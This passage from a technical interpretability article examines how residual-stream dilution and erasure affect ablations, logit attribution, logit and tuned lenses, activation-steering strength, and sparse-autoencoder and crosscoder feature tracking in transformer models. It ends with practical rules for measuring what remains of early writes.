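However, the curve is confounded because increasing k both lets the restricted layers read older writes and reduces the number of restricted layers. With k = 25, the restriction has no effect on the first 25 or so layers, since none of the writes they read are older than that. In a 48-layer model, some of the improvement above k = 25 must come from having fewer restricted layers.

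To keep the number of restricted layers the same, the experiment could test values of k up to 20 and restrict only the layers from 20 onwards, but it then couldn't cover earlier layers. It also wouldn't show that dilution causes the decline in old writes' importance, because late layers may have more use for recent results. If dilution is the cause, old writes should lose importance sooner in models whose norm grows faster, which a comparison of several models could test.

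### Removing one write from one later layer

The earlier experiment on Llama 3.1 70B removed one layer's write from the input of a single later layer. This shows which layer depended on which write, which hiding all old writes at once can't do. Csordás and colleagues found that removing a write directly changed what some distant layers wrote.

They separately mapped the effects on token positions after the removed write and found strong effects in only a few isolated pairs of layers. They associate these pairs with mechanisms that work across several layers and tokens, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it the first time.

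The size of the effect that removing an early write has on a later layer is hard to interpret, because the removal also changes the divisor of the normalization. If the write is at right angles to the rest of the stream and its norm is 30% of the stream's, removing it shortens the stream by 4.6%, so the later layer reads everything else almost 5% more strongly. This could change what that layer writes even if it doesn't read the removed write at all.

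Erasure causes a bigger problem. If the layers in between have already cancelled a write v, subtracting v from a later layer's input inserts −v. For example, a projection ratio of 0.12 would become −0.88. The later layer may then react strongly to a vector that never occurs in a normal run. Since many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write against the stream, this could affect some of the measured pairs. Subtracting only the part of v that is still in the stream would avoid the problem.

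Csordás and colleagues also tested up to which layer the model uses the information at a given token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the whole residual stream at one position, after one layer, with an average over many examples. On an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer when done in the first half of the network but had minimal effect in the second half. The results for a two-hop reasoning question were less clear, but the second half again showed little sign of useful computation. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half at earlier positions likewise had little effect on later positions, except for some layers at the very top.

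By the middle of the network, later positions appear to have read most of what they need from earlier ones. The residual stream at an earlier position still goes through the remaining layers, and a probe might decode early-layer features from it there. But this would be weak evidence that the model still uses those features for the answer.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's write contributes directly to a token's logit. It divides the write by the scale of the final stream and projects the result onto the token's unembedding weights. It leaves out effects that pass through later layers, so an early head can have a tiny attribution and still be essential if those layers use its write.

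The final divisor is the same for every write, so attribution accounts for dilution automatically. Dividing each write by the scale at the layer that produced it would overstate the effect of a layer-5 write in GPT2-XL by a factor of 4.9 relative to a layer-41 write.

Attribution doesn't account for erasure, and in GELU-4L it counts a head's contributions even when later heads cancel them. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since averaging over them can cancel spurious contributions. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt and runs the later layers on the result.

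### Logit and tuned lenses

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Because the normalization divides by the stream's norm at that layer, the result reflects each write's share of the stream at that layer rather than at the output.

A token can therefore fade from the lens without any layer removing it. In the earlier example of exponential growth with writes at right angles to the stream, the layer-5 write's share fell from 29% at layer 5 to 6% at layer 41. A token promoted only by that write would lose most of its lead over other tokens. The projection ratio would show whether the write was still in the stream.

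In Llama 3.1 70B, the lens's output begins to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network, where the layers start to write along the stream instead of against it. From there on, the lens's top five tokens increasingly match the model's final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the prediction. The late layers can do this by reinforcing the prediction, without deleting the stream's earlier contents.

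The logit lens also assumes that early layers represent predictions along the same directions as the last layer. The tuned lens drops this assumption by training a linear map for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one. Like a probe, it can amplify diluted directions, so it may detect a feature that the model's late layers hardly respond to.

The way researchers train the tuned lens limits this amplification. In the implementation that Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, describe, the map is

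x′ = x + Wx + b

and weight decay pushes W towards zero. Without a strong reason to change a direction, the lens leaves it as it is. A diluted feature can therefore remain faint in a tuned lens even if a probe trained specifically for that feature could recover it.

### Steering strength

Activation steering adds a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. To steer a model towards Paris, for example, researchers might subtract its average stream on neutral sentences from its average stream on sentences about Paris, and add the difference while the model processes other text. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that papers usually report steering strength in raw units. But if the stream's norm is 100 at layer 5 and 490 at layer 41, a vector of norm 20 is about 20% of the stream's norm at layer 5 and 4% at layer 41.

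Several 2026 papers set or report the strength of a steering vector relative to the residual stream's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the vector's length to a fraction of the stream's norm at each token and tests fractions from 0 to 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* uses a fraction of the norm at the chosen layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a raw coefficient for the intervention but also reports the relative strength, so that readers can compare layers and models.

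*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues against using the full norm of the stream as the unit of strength, and instead uses the average difference between fearful and neutral scenes. In the vision-language model it studied, that difference had a norm of 33 to 59 at layers 22 to 24, while the stream's norm was about 244 to 391. A vector as long as the stream would have been about seven times as long as that difference and would have made the model's output degenerate. The two approaches are compatible, since one such difference is about 14% of the stream's norm.

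Equal relative strength doesn't give equal effects at different layers. If nothing erases the vector of norm 20 and later writes stay the same, it makes up the same share of the final stream whether researchers add it at layer 5 or layer 41, so it has the same direct effect on the logits. If they give it a 20% share at both layers, the layer-41 vector has a norm of 98 and about 4.9 times the direct effect of the layer-5 vector. Relative strength is the right basis for comparing what the next sublayer reads, but raw norm is better for comparing direct effects on the output.

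Adding a steering vector also changes what later layers write. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates the added vector, which the residual connections carry to the output, from the rest of the steering effect, which includes these changes. More layers can respond to a vector added early, so its total effect can be large despite dilution, or small if later layers cancel it.

Adding a large steering vector also dilutes everything else in the stream. A vector orthogonal to the stream with 20% of its norm lengthens the stream by only 2%, but one as long as the stream lengthens it by 41% and reduces the share of every existing write to 71% of its previous value. Rescaling the steered stream to its original length doesn't change what the next sublayer reads, but it makes later writes larger relative to the stream.

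Preserving the norm doesn't guarantee good results. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared two methods that both keep the norm constant and found that they behaved differently. It also measured how much the norm at a prompt's last token varies across seven models and ten text collections. The variation was consistently smallest after the last layer, so a layer's average norm is a more reliable unit there than earlier in the network.

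Scaling the steering vector to the residual stream norm at each token is risky at position 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm there can be hundreds of times the typical norm, which would make the steering vector longer by the same factor. Leaving out that position or using the median norm of the others avoids this problem.

### Sparse autoencoders at a single layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and represents each stream vector as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has an activation that measures how strongly its direction is present. Researchers use latents as estimates of a model's features and can delete a feature by subtracting its latent's contribution from the stream.

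Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that represent a single token at every layer of several models and measured how much that token's logit changed. In Gemma-2-2B, late deletions lowered the logit much more than early ones. With one set of sparse autoencoders, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. With another set, it was −0.006 and −0.182.

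Across the four combinations of model and SAE that Cho and colleagues compared, early deletions caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption to later layers as late deletions did. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an early deletion has more layers after it to disrupt.

Dilution probably contributes to the weaker effect of early features on the output, but the experiment doesn't show how much. If an early and a late feature each have a 5% share at their own layer, the early one has a smaller share of the final stream. Later layers can also compensate for an early deletion, and the deleted features may have had different shares at their own layers. Comparing features with equal shares of the final stream would control for final share, but not for compensation by later layers.

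The results also vary between SAE families. Cho and colleagues checked whether the token's rank in the logit lens at the same layer stayed within twice its original value after a deletion. It did for 96% to 98% of features in the LlamaScope family, but for only 62% to 71% in most of the other tests. The LlamaScope SAEs were also for different language models than the other SAEs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model. A feature that appears redundant in one SAE may therefore not be redundant in the model.

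### Tracking features across layers

Researchers often compare the dictionaries of SAEs from different layers to find out whether features persist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the same direction can appear in several dictionaries because it stays in the running sum until a later sublayer cancels it. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that most residual stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers.

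Cho and colleagues found a large change in features at the start of the network. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features at layer 0 had no close match at layer 1. Only 16% lacked a match at the next step, and later steps preserved 60% to 70% of features. In Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% had no match at the first step, 51.9% at the second and fewer than 5% at later ones. Even if most features survive each step, few may survive many layers. If each feature had the same independent 65% chance of surviving each step, only 2% would survive nine steps, although stable features probably persist for longer.

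A match between dictionaries also doesn't mean that a feature persists at a particular token. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the residual stream from all layers of a model and expected its latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Many latents were active at several layers over millions of tokens, but at any one token a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. Latents were active at more layers in larger models, where the streams at neighbouring layers are also more similar.

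Dilution could cause some of these latents to switch off. The SAE keeps only the strongest latents for each stream vector, typically 32, and Lawson and colleagues standardized the stream first so that differences in norm between layers would not dominate. A write that stays in the stream but makes up a smaller share of it can therefore drop out of the top 32. But at a growth rate of 4.5%, a latent would lose only about 4% of its activation per layer, so dilution would remove only latents that were already near the cutoff, and it doesn't explain why so many are active at a single layer.

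Another possible explanation is that features change direction, so that a different latent represents them at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues tested a version of this by using tuned lenses to bring the layers into a common set of directions, and the results stayed qualitatively similar. This makes a layer-wide shift a less likely explanation, but individual features could still change direction separately.

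In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) allowed a feature's direction to change between layers. They used a crosscoder, an SAE that reads several layers at once and gives each latent a separate direction for every layer. In preliminary work on an 18-layer model, they normalized each layer's activations and compared the lengths and directions of each latent's vectors across layers. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weakened, often gradually, on either side of it. Their directions were more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially.

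Under dilution alone, a write should keep its direction and, since each layer has been normalized, shorten only as fast as the stream grows. If the stream grows 4.5% per layer, the write would still have 47% of its initial length after 17 layers. Dilution may partly explain the gradual declines, but it can't explain the changes in direction or the increase in strength before the peak. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual connections do not simply pass these features along unchanged.

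A second crosscoder, trained on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, suggests one way that directions could drift. Many features appeared in both places, but often along quite different directions, so the MLP may write a feature again along a new direction while the original write stays in the stream. The new copy would counteract dilution, but late components would depend on it instead of the early write.

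The lengths of a crosscoder latent's vectors can overstate how many layers the latent depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models. They removed the activations of one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input and measured how much each latent changed. On a scale from 1 (the latent depends on a single layer) to 8 (it depends on all eight equally), the average was about 2. The same scale applied to the vector lengths gave more than 7.

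This result describes what the crosscoder reads rather than what the language model uses. If a feature is present at all eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it at one and reconstruct it at the others, so low dependence on the other layers doesn't mean the feature is absent there. When Demou and colleagues randomly hid layers during training and made the layers share parameters, the average dependence roughly doubled, so dependence partly reflects how the crosscoder is trained.

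Similarity in direction is also a poor guide to which features cause one another. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how a feature already in the stream and a feature in an MLP's write combine to produce a feature at the next layer, in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They deleted the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the resulting feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases in Pythia-160M, neither source feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting feature. The same was true of 53.6% of strong cases in Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

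Features already in the stream also strongly influenced what the MLP wrote. Among 4,096 high-ranking pairs of stream and MLP features in Pythia-160M, deleting the stream feature changed the MLP feature by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of cases. Both experiments cover a single step between neighbouring layers, so they don't show how strongly an MLP responds to a feature from many layers earlier.

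### Practical rules for measuring what remains

When an early feature seems to disappear, the projection ratio and a probe together can rule out several explanations. The table shows the results expected if interference is weak enough for the probe to work.

| What happened to the early write | Projection ratio | Probe at the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Later writes diluted it | Near 1 | Succeeds |
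| A later component erased it | Near 0 | Fails |
| A later component copied it to a new direction | Near 1 | Succeeds, possibly by reading the copy |
| Later components copied it and erased the original | Near 0 | Succeeds by reading the copy |

Neither measurement shows whether the model still uses the write. Testing this requires removing what remains of the write from a late component's input and measuring the response, once with the normalization divisor held fixed and once with it recomputed. The difference between the two results shows how much of the response comes from rescaling the rest of the input.

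Some further rules apply to most of these tools:

- Report a write's share beside its raw norm, and name the layer at which the share applies.
- For steering, give the raw length of the vector, its share where it enters the stream and its share of the final stream.
- Compare features across layers on the same tokens as well as by direction, since a direction can exist in both dictionaries without being active at both layers for the same word.
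- Repeat any claim that a feature is redundant or has disappeared with a second SAE, preferably from a different family.
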